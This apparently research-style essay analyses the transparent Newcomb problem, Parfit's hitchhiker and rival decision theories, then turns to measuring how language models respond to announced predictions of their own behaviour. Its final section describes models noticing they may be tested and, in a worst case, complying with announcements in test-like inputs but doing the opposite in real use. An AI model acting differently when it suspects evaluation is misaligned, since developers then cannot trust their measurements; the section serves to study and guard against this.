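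None of these experiments tests a visible prediction. Frank's players chose in a prisoner's dilemma without knowing whether their partners had trusted them. The traveller at the cash machine knows that the driver trusted her, because she would not be there otherwise. Manson and colleagues note that most people in such games are conditional cooperators, whose choices depend partly on whether they expect the other person to cooperate. For them, proof of the driver's trust could be a reason to pay, so someone who defected in the laboratory might still pay the driver.

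## Whether to act as predicted once the reward is in view

Drescher's rule makes the transparent Newcomb problem consistent for every agent, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do. Suppose she finds $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about how people respond to a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that on the most common view she should take both boxes. But Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many of his undergraduates who took one box in the ordinary problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also led to leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent.

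### Three calculations in front of a full box

A follower of CDT holds fixed whatever her act cannot affect, including the million in front of her. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both. Unlike in the ordinary problem, she can see that the box is full, so she doesn't have to consider the possibility that it is empty.

A follower of EDT can already see that the box is full, so taking one box would give her no further evidence about its contents. Taking both would mean that the predictor had made one of its rare mistakes, but the million would still be there. She too compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both.

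A follower of FDT calculates differently.

1. She treats her choice as the output of her decision procedure when its input is "the second box is full". The predictor has modelled the same procedure with the same input.
2. She supposes that the output is "take one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor gets this right, and she wins $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it wrongly leaves the box empty, and what she does then depends on her response to an empty box. If *q* is the probability that she would take both on seeing an empty box, her average is $990,000 + $10 × *q*.
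3. She supposes instead that the output is "take both". With probability 0.01 the predictor wrongly fills the box and she wins $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 the box is empty, and she wins $1,000 × *q* on average. The total is $10,010 + $990 × *q*.
4. Taking one box comes out ahead whatever *q* is. Since she has no reason to refuse $1,000 when the other box is empty, *q* should be 1, and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000.

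The third step is odd because, while looking at a million dollars, she imagines that if she took both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty box. She uses what she sees only to identify which of her possible responses she is now choosing, not to rule out the cases in which the box is empty.

The same calculation applies when the first box holds more than $1,000. If it holds *T* dollars, a follower of FDT leaves it behind whenever 0.98 × 1,000,000 is greater than 0.99 × *T*, that is, whenever *T* is below about $989,900. She would leave $989,000 in plain view, although nobody could now take the million from her. Someone who finds it easy to leave $1,000 may find the reasoning less appealing when the sum is that large.

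The same reasoning applies to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuse to pay. A follower of FDT compares an expected loss of $10,990 for agents who pay with $990,000 for agents who don't, and pays.

Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money is more vivid in the transparent Newcomb problem and death in the desert is more vivid in Parfit's hitchhiker, where refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions are too sensitive to framing to be trusted. But the moral difference may be more than framing, since real people care about their integrity and about doing the right thing, as a commenter under Schwarz's post points out. If keeping her word is worth more than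 $1,000 to the traveller, she should pay according to CDT as well. The intuition that she should pay therefore supports FDT only if we still have it when she cares about nothing except money and survival, and it is harder to be confident that such a person should pay.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. In one, they point out that followers of CDT and EDT would both gladly commit, before the predictor examines them, to taking only one box even when they see that it is full. The commitment raises their average winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so it is worth up to $979,010 to them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make this commitment, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. An agent who does so doesn't have to foresee the problem or spend money on contracts.

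Without this option, an agent has to commit herself in time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a contract to the ordinary Newcomb problem. For $300,000, the agent can bind herself to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes, which makes taking both worse than taking one. Their causal agent signs only if the prediction hasn't been made yet, since otherwise her signature can't affect it. Their evidential agent doesn't sign, because she will take one box anyway. If the boxes were transparent, the contract would be useful to her, but only before she saw what was in them. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the general point that a follower of EDT must understand the whole situation and have a chance to commit before she learns what is in the boxes. She doesn't meet these conditions if she walks into a room and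 finds two full boxes.

Schwarz accepts that an agent should bind herself to take one box if she can do so before the prediction, but he denies that it follows that she should choose one box. On his view, binding turns her later self into an automaton that executes a plan, so she takes one box without deciding to. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, although no agent could rationally decide to. This is close to Parfit's "rational irrationality", except that the later act comes from a mechanism rather than a motive.

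Schwarz's distinction does block the inference, but accepting it means accepting that followers of CDT would arrange to stop following the theory whenever they saw such a game coming. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They report that two defenders of CDT, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. Part of this disagreement is about the word "rational". Both sides agree about which kind of agent gets the million, and they agree that someone who has not bound herself could have $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

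### Paying not to look

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT on this ground, since an agent who follows it would pay for a blindfold. Everitt and colleagues work out such a case, "Newcomb with Looking", in which the second box is opaque but the agent may look inside before she chooses. An agent who follows EDT refuses to look, because not looking is worth $979,000 to her. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and can expect $990,000. If she looks, she will take both, and because the predictor will probably have foreseen this, she can expect $11,000.

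The causal agent in their example is indifferent to looking, because she takes both boxes either way and receives the same amount. The argument from information therefore counts against EDT but not against CDT.

It may not be decisive against EDT either. Information can't hurt a sensible agent if nobody else responds to whether she has it, but here the predictor does, since it forecasts what she will do after looking. She is hurt because the predictor expects an informed agent to behave differently, and this can happen to players in many games.

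A blindfold also works as a binding device, because an agent who can't see the million can't act on seeing it. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that lacking such devices does not make an agent irrational. In their example, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and offers Eve all of them within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 for her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off, so she accepts every piece and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

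Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is no fault in the agents or in standard decision theory. A follower of EDT who has no blindfold can give the same defence. Meacham points out that this defence doesn't help a follower of CDT as much. In the ordinary problem, if the predictor makes its forecast before she is born, she can't influence it by binding herself, so she takes both boxes even when she is able to do so.

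Meacham rejects the defence altogether. Giving Eve a way to bind herself gives her extra options and so changes the problem, and doing well in the changed problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. Omniscience would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to an agent who lacks it. He allows that the defence would work if no decision rule could avoid the disaster without binding, but he describes one that does, "cohesive decision theory". Under this rule, an agent performs the act that belongs to whichever complete strategy looks best given her initial beliefs. If Eve follows the evidential version, she leaves the $1,000 behind without having bound herself to do so.

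Meacham points out an awkward consequence of his own rule. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes in. Her best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she doesn't believe she will refrain from drinking. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box based on what an agent would do, not on the best strategy she could have had. If she plans to leave the $1,000 but would take it once she saw it, the predictor leaves the box empty despite her plan.

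### Whether the game rewards irrationality

The argument from wealth is the simplest of the three, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two depend on it. Followers of FDT almost always see a full box, and followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one. Proponents of the argument doubt that CDT and EDT are rational, because their followers usually end up poorer.

Gibbard and Harper's reply, from the 1970s, is that if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and pays well for it, irrational people will be well paid, but this doesn't make them rational. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that defenders of CDT can describe the case consistently. An opponent will deny that an act can be irrational when people who will predictably perform it get a million dollars for it.

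Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some games reward bad theories. Someone could hand out money to people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that we should choose alphabetically. But that game rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they would do, so anyone who would leave the $1,000 can get the million. They therefore consider Newcomb's problem fair.

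Schwarz's "Newcomb's Revenge" is also fair by that standard, since its demon responds only to what people would do, but it has the opposite result. The demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it finds that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and leaves the box empty if she would take only one. Everybody should take both boxes in the demon's own game. If they do, and the demon reads them correctly, those disposed to take both in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and those disposed to take one leave with $1,000.

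To adapt this to transparent boxes, suppose the demon forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box under Drescher's rule, with 99% accuracy, and rewards those who would take both. They average $991,000, while those who would leave the $1,000 average $11,000. This $980,000 gap is almost exactly what agents gain by leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem. If an agent is equally likely to meet the predictor and the demon, the two policies earn her about the same on average. A follower of FDT who expected to meet both should take this into account, because the demon also models her response to a full box. She should leave the $1,000 only if predictors are at least slightly more common than demons.

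A commenter under Schwarz's post replies that situations that reward trustworthiness are much more common, since people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, and almost nobody rewards a person for being untrustworthy. That seems right, and it makes the argument from wealth fairly strong for anyone who expects to need the trust of strangers. But the argument then depends on which dispositions make people richer in our world, and its conclusion could be different in another.

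Neal doubts that the argument favours FDT even in Newcomb's problem. He thinks it would count against FDT as much as against CDT in the realistic version he constructs, which implies that followers of FDT would take both boxes there. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 only if the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and does not merely correlate with her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate mere correlation with a lesion that makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer. A follower of FDT who wants to smoke does so, because having the lesion does not depend on how she decides. She likewise has no reason to leave the $1,000 if the predictor's evidence is more like a lesion than like a model of her reasoning.

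### Observations that a perfect predictor rules out

If the predictor is never wrong, someone who would take both boxes never sees a full one. So an agent who sees a full box and wonders whether to take both is considering something that can't happen, and it isn't obvious what she is evaluating.

The difficulty is worst for EDT, because an EDT agent would have to average her winnings over cases that don't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that an agent ignores any act she gives probability zero. An agent who was certain that the predictor was perfect would therefore take one box, the only act left to consider, but at 99.9999% accuracy she would take both. Her choice changes because of how the formula treats acts with probability zero, not because she has any new reason to leave the $1,000.

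Arbital removes the difficulty by stipulating that the predictor could be wrong, and Everitt and colleagues similarly require an agent's model of the world to give every available act a nonzero probability. The stipulation excludes perfect predictors, but this seems a small loss, because any reasons for leaving the $1,000 when the predictor is 99.9999% accurate should not depend on the remaining 0.0001%.

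In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong keeps the predictor perfect and relaxes the assumption that the agent sees a full box. If the predictor is never wrong and fills the box only for people who would take just one box on seeing it full, then someone who takes both boxes can't have seen the million. Leong had earlier proposed erasing the assumption that she sees it from the description of the problem, but came to think it better to assume that either she or the predictor's model of her sees a full box.

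Both choices are now possible. If she would take one box, she really sees the million and takes it. If she would take both, the full box appears only in the model, and she finds an empty one. Taking one box gives the better outcome. A follower of FDT compares the same outcomes, which with a perfect predictor are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

A commenter wrote a short computer program to show that taking both boxes had been a consistent policy all along. The program calls the agent's procedure with a full box as its input, gets the answer "both", and leaves the real box empty. Leong replied that the program already contains the relaxed assumption. In the literal problem, the agent herself is looking at a million dollars, so only one choice is possible. Leong thinks people treat the relaxed problem as the same one because of social convention, not mathematics. A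 defender of taking both boxes can reject that convention and insist that the question was what to do after really seeing the million, in which case the relaxed problem is a different one.

Some people reach the same advice without changing the description. If the predictor works by simulating the agent in front of a full box, then an agent who sees a full box can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so even a follower of CDT could have a reason to take one box. Suppose she cares only about the real agent's winnings and gives probability *s* to being the simulation. Leaving the $1,000 gains the real agent at least $999,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is not. She should leave it whenever *s* × 999,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000, which holds when *s* is above one in a thousand.

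Leong thinks people who argue this way are confused. To predict a choice, a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of a mind that make decisions, not everything that makes the agent who she is. The simulation might have the opposite goals and choose whatever it thinks is worst, so long as its choices match hers. One commenter objected that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation of her, so a decision theory can't have separate rules for them.

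A more basic limitation is that many predictors don't simulate anyone. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker looks at the traveller's face and asks some questions. This doesn't create a simulated traveller at a cash machine, so a traveller who finds herself at one can be confident that she is real. If she should still pay, it must be for some reason other than doubt about whether she is real. The argument also fails for a selfish agent who thinks she may be simulated but doesn't care what happens to the original.

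### Updatelessness or a new kind of dependence

Unlike followers of CDT, followers of FDT evaluate a policy without conditioning on what they have seen and count effects that follow logically from their decision procedure as well as physical effects. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features. They call a theory *updateless* if its followers choose a decision rule without conditioning on their observations, and *updateful* if they choose an act after conditioning on them. Each kind can be evidential, causal or functional, which gives six theories.

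To tell the six apart, they also use the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against another with identical source code. The agent's choice can't physically affect her twin's, but the same code produces both choices.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both | cooperate |
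| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, every updateful theory leads to taking both boxes and every updateless theory to taking one, whatever kind of dependence the theory uses. An agent can therefore leave the $1,000 without accepting anything unusual about logic or causation, as long as she judges her policy as if she had not yet seen what is in the boxes. The kind of dependence does matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where followers of updateless CDT defect because their policy does not physically cause their twin's.

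Choosing a policy is not enough to make an agent take only one box after seeing what is inside. Everitt and colleagues describe two evidential agents, one that treats only its next act as evidence and one that treats its entire future policy as evidence. Both refuse to look into the box. The second agent still conditions on what it has seen so far, so it knows that it would take both boxes if it looked. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly argue that an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on the observation.

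Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends an updateless causal theory. Barnett thinks CDT has the right idea of dependence and goes wrong only in neglecting predictors and simulations. On this theory, an agent refuses to condition on some of what she observes. Barnett admits this is counterintuitive but considers it a virtue when she has to give others reliable assurances. However, an agent's policy can cause the forecast only if the policy exists before the predictor examines her. In Meacham's example, the forecast is made before the agent's birth, so a causal theorist would have to say that her policy existed before she did, or else give up the verdict.

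Arbital seems to contradict the table. It concludes that agents following timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, still take one box in a version without the updateless feature. After seeing the full box, such an agent reasons that if her procedure had returned "take both", the box would have been empty. In MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT, the agent instead holds the observation fixed, so the box remains full in every case she imagines.

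*Operationalizing FDT*, an online post from 2026, identifies the choice behind this disagreement. When a follower of CDT imagines a different act, she cuts the act off from its usual causes and works out the consequences. These all lie in the future, so she never has to decide how to treat consequences she has already observed. A follower of FDT does, because in Parfit's hitchhiker whether she is in town depends on whether her procedure pays the driver, and she already knows that she is in town. She can either keep that knowledge while imagining that she refuses to pay, or set it aside and work out again whether she is in town.

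She refuses to pay if she remembers that she has been rescued, but if she forgets, she imagines herself still in the desert and pays. Whether she also cuts her procedure off from its causes makes no difference here. Arbital's agent appears to forget and MacDermott's updateful agent to remember, so they give different answers despite their similar names. This forgetting is more selective than updatelessness, since she sets aside only what depends on her own choice and can still use her other observations. The post ultimately recommends that she never update on observations, but for a separate reason, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

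To follow this advice, an agent needs a diagram of which logical facts depend on which. Yudkowsky and Soares called finding these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover them by observation and experiment. *Operationalizing FDT* starts with an intuitive guess and checks it against the agent's probabilities. If one fact affects another only through a third, learning the third should make the other two independent.

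The check fails once she knows the facts, because certainties aren't correlated with anything. She would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, or count two statements as dependent when their shortest proofs share steps. The post gives no worked-out procedure for either and relies on intuition to draw the first diagram.

Intuition is probably good enough for the traveller at the cash machine, since everyone agrees that the lift depended on whether she would pay. It is harder to say whether she should ignore having already had the lift when she decides whether to pay. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves readers free to hold that she shouldn't ignore it, and that she should pay only if she had committed to paying beforehand.

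## Choices tied to a share index, a coin toss or a long calculation

The agent can also make her response to a full box depend on something outside herself, such as the weather or a share price. The predictor is then reliable about her only if it can also reliably predict the weather or the share price. If she can see its prediction of her response, she gets a forecast of the weather or the share price.

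Arbital gives an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. The agent has until the end of the day to choose. The predictor follows Drescher's rule, so it fills the second box if and only if it expects her to take just that box after seeing it full. She resolves to take one box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, closes higher that day.

1. She sees that the second box is full, so the predictor expects her to take only that box.
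2. She will do so only if the index rises, so the predictor must expect it to rise.
3. She borrows money and buys call options, which let her buy at a fixed price later and so pay off if the index rises.
4. At the end of the day she keeps her resolution. If the index has risen, she leaves the $1,000 behind, and if it has fallen, she takes both boxes.

If the index is equally likely to rise or fall and the predictor is right 99% of the time either way, seeing a full box raises her estimate of the chance of a rise from 50% to 99%.

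The method works only for someone who really would leave the $1,000. A follower of CDT would take both boxes when the day ended, however the index had moved, so an accurate predictor would leave her box empty. The predictor must also have foreseen the agent's resolution, since it filled the box before the agent made it.

The forecast costs her money because she now finds a full box only about half the time. If she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, she averages $500,505 from the boxes, compared with $990,010 for a conformer who ignores the index. She has to make up the difference by trading. If she can bet on a rise at even odds, and does so only when she sees a full box, she needs to stake almost $1 million each time to break even on average. To profit, she has to stake more, for example by borrowing several million dollars for a day.

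### What she can infer from an empty box

An empty box is harder to interpret. Under Drescher's rule, it means the predictor expected her to take both boxes at the end of a day on which she had seen a full one, which is not the day she is living through. Arbital says she should buy put options, which pay off if the index falls, only if she is confident of two things.

- The index will move the same way whatever she buys. The forecast was about a day on which she bought call options, and a large enough order can move prices.
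- She would have made the same resolution in front of a full box. If she would instead have decided to take both boxes regardless, her box would be empty whatever the index was going to do.

If she is right about both, she can bet every time, and a stake of about $500,000 is enough to break even.

Under the act-based rule, the predictor forecasts what she will actually do today. If she follows the index whichever box she sees, an empty box means the predictor expects the index to fall today. But suppose her orders were so large, and other traders reacted to them so strongly, that the index fell whenever she bought calls and rose whenever she bought puts. After seeing a full box, she would buy calls, the index would fall, and she would take both boxes. After seeing an empty one, she would buy puts, the index would rise, and she would take one. She would be an unintentional contrarian, and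 neither forecast could come true.

### What the predictor has to know

Under Drescher's rule, a predictor can be 99% accurate about every possible agent without contradiction, but such a predictor may still be physically impossible. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that anything able to predict reliably whether a person will take one box must simulate her in so much detail that the simulation amounts to another copy of her. Even a perfect copy would not be enough to predict the agent who follows the index, because the copy would also be waiting for the closing price. Similarly, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker might see that a traveller sincerely intends to pay if and only if the index rises, and still not know whether she will pay.

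An agent can also tie her choice to an event that nobody could foresee. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner published Nozick's replies to readers' letters. One of the readers, the physicist George Fredericks, objected that the predictor would have to collect information faster than light, because it would need to know about every light signal that was going to reach the agent's eyes. Ismael raises the same obstacle for the lamp box. This obstacle matters little for most people, whose choice doesn't depend on a stray flash of light. But suppose an agent resolves to take one box if and only if a lamp on Mars, controlled by a random device, is lit when she looks through a telescope. Light from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive, so a predictor on Earth that fills the box two minutes before she looks can't know what she will see.

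To predict every possible agent with 99% accuracy, a predictor would therefore have to foresee anything an agent might consult, including share prices or the state of a lamp on Mars. It would have to foresee far less to be 99% accurate about the agents it actually meets, provided that few of them consult such things.

### Betting after hearing whether the bet will win

In Arntzenius's baseball bets, an infallible predictor tells the agent before she bets whether she will win, which depends on both her choice of team and the result of the game. Over the ten games that Meacham describes, a follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox, who usually lose, and can expect to end up $7 behind. A follower of CDT who ignores the announcements and backs the Yankees can expect to end up $7 ahead.

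The agent's bet determines what she can learn about the game from an announcement. If she is certain to back the Red Sox and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Yankees will win. If she is certain to back the Yankees, the same announcement implies that the Red Sox will win.

This causes a problem for a bettor who follows CDT. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that this bettor doesn't know which theory he follows and has no opinion about which bet he will place. Suppose instead that he knows he always backs the Yankees. If he hears that he will lose, he can infer that the Red Sox will win, so CDT recommends backing them. If he does, he wins, and the announcement was false. The table shows which announcements can be true for each way of betting.

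| Betting policy | When the Yankees are about to win | When the Red Sox are about to win |
|---|---|---|
| Always Yankees | only "you will win" | only "you will lose" |
| Always Red Sox | only "you will lose" | only "you will win" |
| Yankees if told "win", Red Sox if told "lose" | either | neither |
| Red Sox if told "win", Yankees if told "lose" | neither | either |

The organisers have to bar the last two policies. Once a follower of CDT knows his own habits, he starts to back the Yankees if told "win" and the Red Sox if told "lose". The $7 gain therefore depends on the bettor not knowing his own habits, as well as on his theory.

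Arntzenius blames the loss on treating "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" as fixed circumstances. Winning is correlated with the choice of bet, since 90% of bets on the Yankees win and only 10% of bets on the Red Sox do. He thinks an agent should treat the contents of Newcomb's boxes as fixed even though they are also correlated with the choice, so he doesn't reject this treatment for every circumstance correlated with the choice.

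Meacham points out that a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcements. She expects to end up $14 better off over the ten games by doing so, and would therefore pay up to $14 to bind herself or wear earplugs.

### Coin tossers

An agent can also let a coin decide. If the coin is fair and the predictor can't foresee how it will land, the predictor will be right half the time, whether or not it shows its forecast. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, observe that an agent who can set the odds of her choice independently of the prediction can influence the predictor's accuracy. If she takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast, no predictor can be right more than 75% of the time.

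Nozick dealt with such agents by adding a rule that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to base her choice on a random event. The predictor can follow this rule without knowing how the coin will land, because it only needs to know her method of choosing. The rule would probably also defeat the share-index scheme, because the agent would find an empty box every day and learn nothing about the market.

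Neal finds the restriction unmotivated, and suggests it would seem odd for the predictor to withhold the million from anyone whose deliberations involved logarithms. Arbital's entry on *Newcomb's problem* objects that the agent's reward should not depend on how she reaches her choice, and proposes instead that the predictor can foresee coin tosses. With transparent boxes, this again gives the agent a free forecast. If she has resolved to take one box on heads, she can infer from a full box that her coin will land heads, and can bet a bystander that it will.

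A simpler approach would be to forecast whichever choice is more likely, but then an agent can earn slightly more by randomising. Suppose she would take only the full box 51% of the time and both boxes the other 49%. The predictor fills the box every time, so she always gets the million, and 49% of the time she also gets the $1,000. She averages $1,000,490, which is $490 more than someone who always takes one box, and the predictor is right about her only 51% of the time.

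Neal mentions another rule, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which the predictor fills the box with the same probability *p* that the agent takes one box. We can adapt it to transparent boxes by letting *p* be the chance that she takes one box on seeing it full. If she takes both whenever the second is empty, she averages

1,000 + 1,000,000 × *p* − 1,000 × *p*²

dollars. This is highest when *p* is 1, so she no longer gains by randomising. But the predictor is now right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For an agent with *p* = 0.8, that is 68%, when it could have been right 80% of the time by always forecasting one box.

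Randomising can reveal a hidden forecast. In an example of Neal's, half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly and forecasts each player's likelier choice, so it is right 80% of the time. A player who knows that her probability of taking one box is 0.8 can deduce that the predictor forecast one box for her. She then knows that the million is there before her randomising device gives a result, just as if the box were transparent.

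### Working out what is in a closed box

An agent can also randomise in her head. Neal imagines someone who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number have an even sum. She hasn't added them up, so the result is random as far as she knows, but a predictor that has her number can add the digits. If she then sees a full box, she learns that the sum is even without doing the addition herself.

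Whether the agent can see the prediction can also depend on how much arithmetic she does. Gardner's column describes a variant by Newcomb in which the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the second box, and the agent wins the million only if the number is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if it expects her to take just that box. Newcomb meant this as a difficulty for people who believe in backward causation, but the agent could also be allowed to read the slip before she chooses. If the number is 8,633, she may have no idea at first what the predictor expects. After a few minutes with a pencil, she can find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the predictor expects her to take both boxes.

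The same is true of an ordinary opaque box if the agent knows how the predictor works and can simulate it. Gary Drescher posed such a problem, known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much she can compute, rather than on a detailed simulation of her. She follows an updateless theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

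1. She simulates the predictor and finds out what it forecast.
2. The forecast is now a certainty for her, and it stays the same whichever choice she imagines making. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better.
3. The predictor knows that she will reason like this, so it forecasts that she will take both boxes and leaves the second one empty.
4. Her simulation correctly shows an empty box. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

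If she could not run the simulation, she would take one box, and a predictor that understood this would give her the million, $999,000 more than she gets with the extra computing power.

An updateless agent sets aside what she has seen, but this doesn't help if she still relies on everything she can calculate. She would also have to set aside the result of her simulation, or decide before running it. Not running it is like an EDT agent's refusal to look into the box, but it is harder to know what to avoid, because looking is a single act and any calculation might reveal the forecast.

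*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game that shows the same disadvantage without boxes. A human and an agent that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. If the human writes 9, the agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1. The human gets nine times as much because the agent can predict her and she can count on it to adjust to whatever she writes.

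### Who has more computing power

If the predictor and the agent each try to simulate the other in full, neither finishes, because the predictor has to simulate the agent simulating the predictor, and so on. Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven still applies even if the predictor and the agent find shortcuts. When the agent intends to contradict the forecast, at least one of them must run out of time or make a mistake.

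The conflict comes from the contradiction, not from the mutual prediction. If two programs each do a long calculation, ignore the result and take one box, each can predict the other perfectly by reading its last line.

A closed box hides the forecast from an agent who has far less computing power than the predictor, because she can't finish simulating the predictor before she has to choose. An agent with far more computing power than the predictor may be able to work out the forecast even when the box is closed, and a contrarian who can do this will always choose the opposite of what was predicted.

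The weaker predictor can still use a rule like Drescher's and fill the box if and only if the agent would take just that box after calculating that it was full. The predictor can apply this rule without reproducing all her calculations, because it needs to know only how she would respond to that one result, which may be clear from a few lines of her code.

The predictor could also set a time limit. Suppose it runs the agent's program for a million steps, fills the box if she has chosen one box by then, and leaves it empty otherwise. Doing this takes the predictor more than a million steps, so an agent who simulates it step by step can't finish within the limit. However powerful she is, she has to choose without knowing the forecast if she wants the box to be full.

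## AI systems that are told how they will behave

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes text as input and produces text as output. Its policy is what it would output for each possible input, and anyone who has the model can sample that policy. To learn how the model responds when told that it will refuse a request, a developer can put that prediction and the request in the input, run the model a thousand times and count the refusals, then repeat the test with a different prediction. One run can't influence the next, because every run starts from the same stored numbers and receives only its own input.

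A developer can tell a model that it will refuse, observe what it does, then return it to the same state and tell it that it will comply. The developer can repeat this for every prediction on a list. A psychologist can't do the same with a person, because nobody can return the person to the state she was in before she heard the first prediction.

### Finding an announcement that comes true

1. List the announcements the model might receive, word for word, and include the case of no announcement.
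2. Put each one into the input the model will have in use, and run the model many times.
3. For each announcement, work out the share of runs in which the model did what the announcement forecast.
4. Keep the announcements whose share is at least as high as the accuracy the predictor wants to claim. These are the self-consistent predictions.

In an invented example, the developer runs the model 1,000 times in each condition on a borderline request, and the predictor's target is to be right at least 95% of the time.

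| Announcement in the input | Refuses | Complies | Accuracy of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 380 | no forecast |
| "You will refuse this request" | 970 | 30 | 97% |
| "You will comply with this request" | 40 | 960 | 96% |

Both announcements pass, so this model is a conformer. For a contrarian model, the last two rows would be roughly reversed, and neither announcement would pass.

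With 1,000 runs, the measured shares are accurate to within about a percentage point. To be reasonably sure that an announcement is right 99.9% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

If no announcement passes, the developer can try announcing odds. Suppose a second model refuses 40% of the time when the input gives a 0% chance of refusal and 80% of the time when it gives a 100% chance, rising linearly in between. The developer announces 50% and measures 60%, announces 60% and measures 64%, then announces 64% and measures 65.6%. The figures converge on two-thirds, the only announced chance that matches this model's refusal rate. This works because each extra point in the announced figure raises the refusal rate by only 0.4 points. If each extra point changes the refusal rate by more than one point, the figures can move away from the matching value, and the developer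 has to test many values between 0% and 100% to find a match.

### Whether tests resemble use

The samples are informative only if the model responds in tests as it does in use. If the test and real inputs were identical, the model would have to respond the same way to both, since it has no other information. But test inputs usually differ from real ones. The user is fictional, the files are too tidy, or the request is a little too convenient, and a capable model may notice.

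According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on the report that Anthropic published with that model, Opus 4.8 stated more often than other recent Anthropic models that it might be in a test. Another of Anthropic's measurements suggested the opposite, but the company seemed confident that this second measurement was wrong. It is easy to notice when a model says it suspects a test, but harder when the model responds to the suspicion without mentioning it.

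In the worst case, a model does what it is told it will do when its input looks like a test, and does the opposite when it doesn't. Every announcement would then pass the procedure but be false in use. A developer could guard against this by adding randomly chosen announcements to a small share of real conversations about harmless requests. Like filling some of Newcomb's boxes at random, this shows how the model responds to both announcements when the input is real.

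The samples also go out of date. Any further training changes the model's weights, and a model with new tools may do something it could not do before, such as running copies of itself to work out what the predictor found.

### What models do with descriptions of themselves

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows a language model a forecast of its own next action and records whether the model then does as forecast. This is surprising, because the experiment would take few resources and no special access. The closest work is *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), which trains agents to list the next few actions they will take in tasks such as online shopping. This training uses a separate copy of the conversation, so the forecast is not in the agent's input when it acts.

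There is more evidence about descriptions of what a model is like. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) studies beliefs about oneself, such as being unlovable. Its main experiments instil a belief by training, but it also reports experiments that put the belief in the prompt, as a single sentence, a character description, or a description with examples. The choices of all ten models shifted towards the belief, by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points with the most effective kind of prompt.

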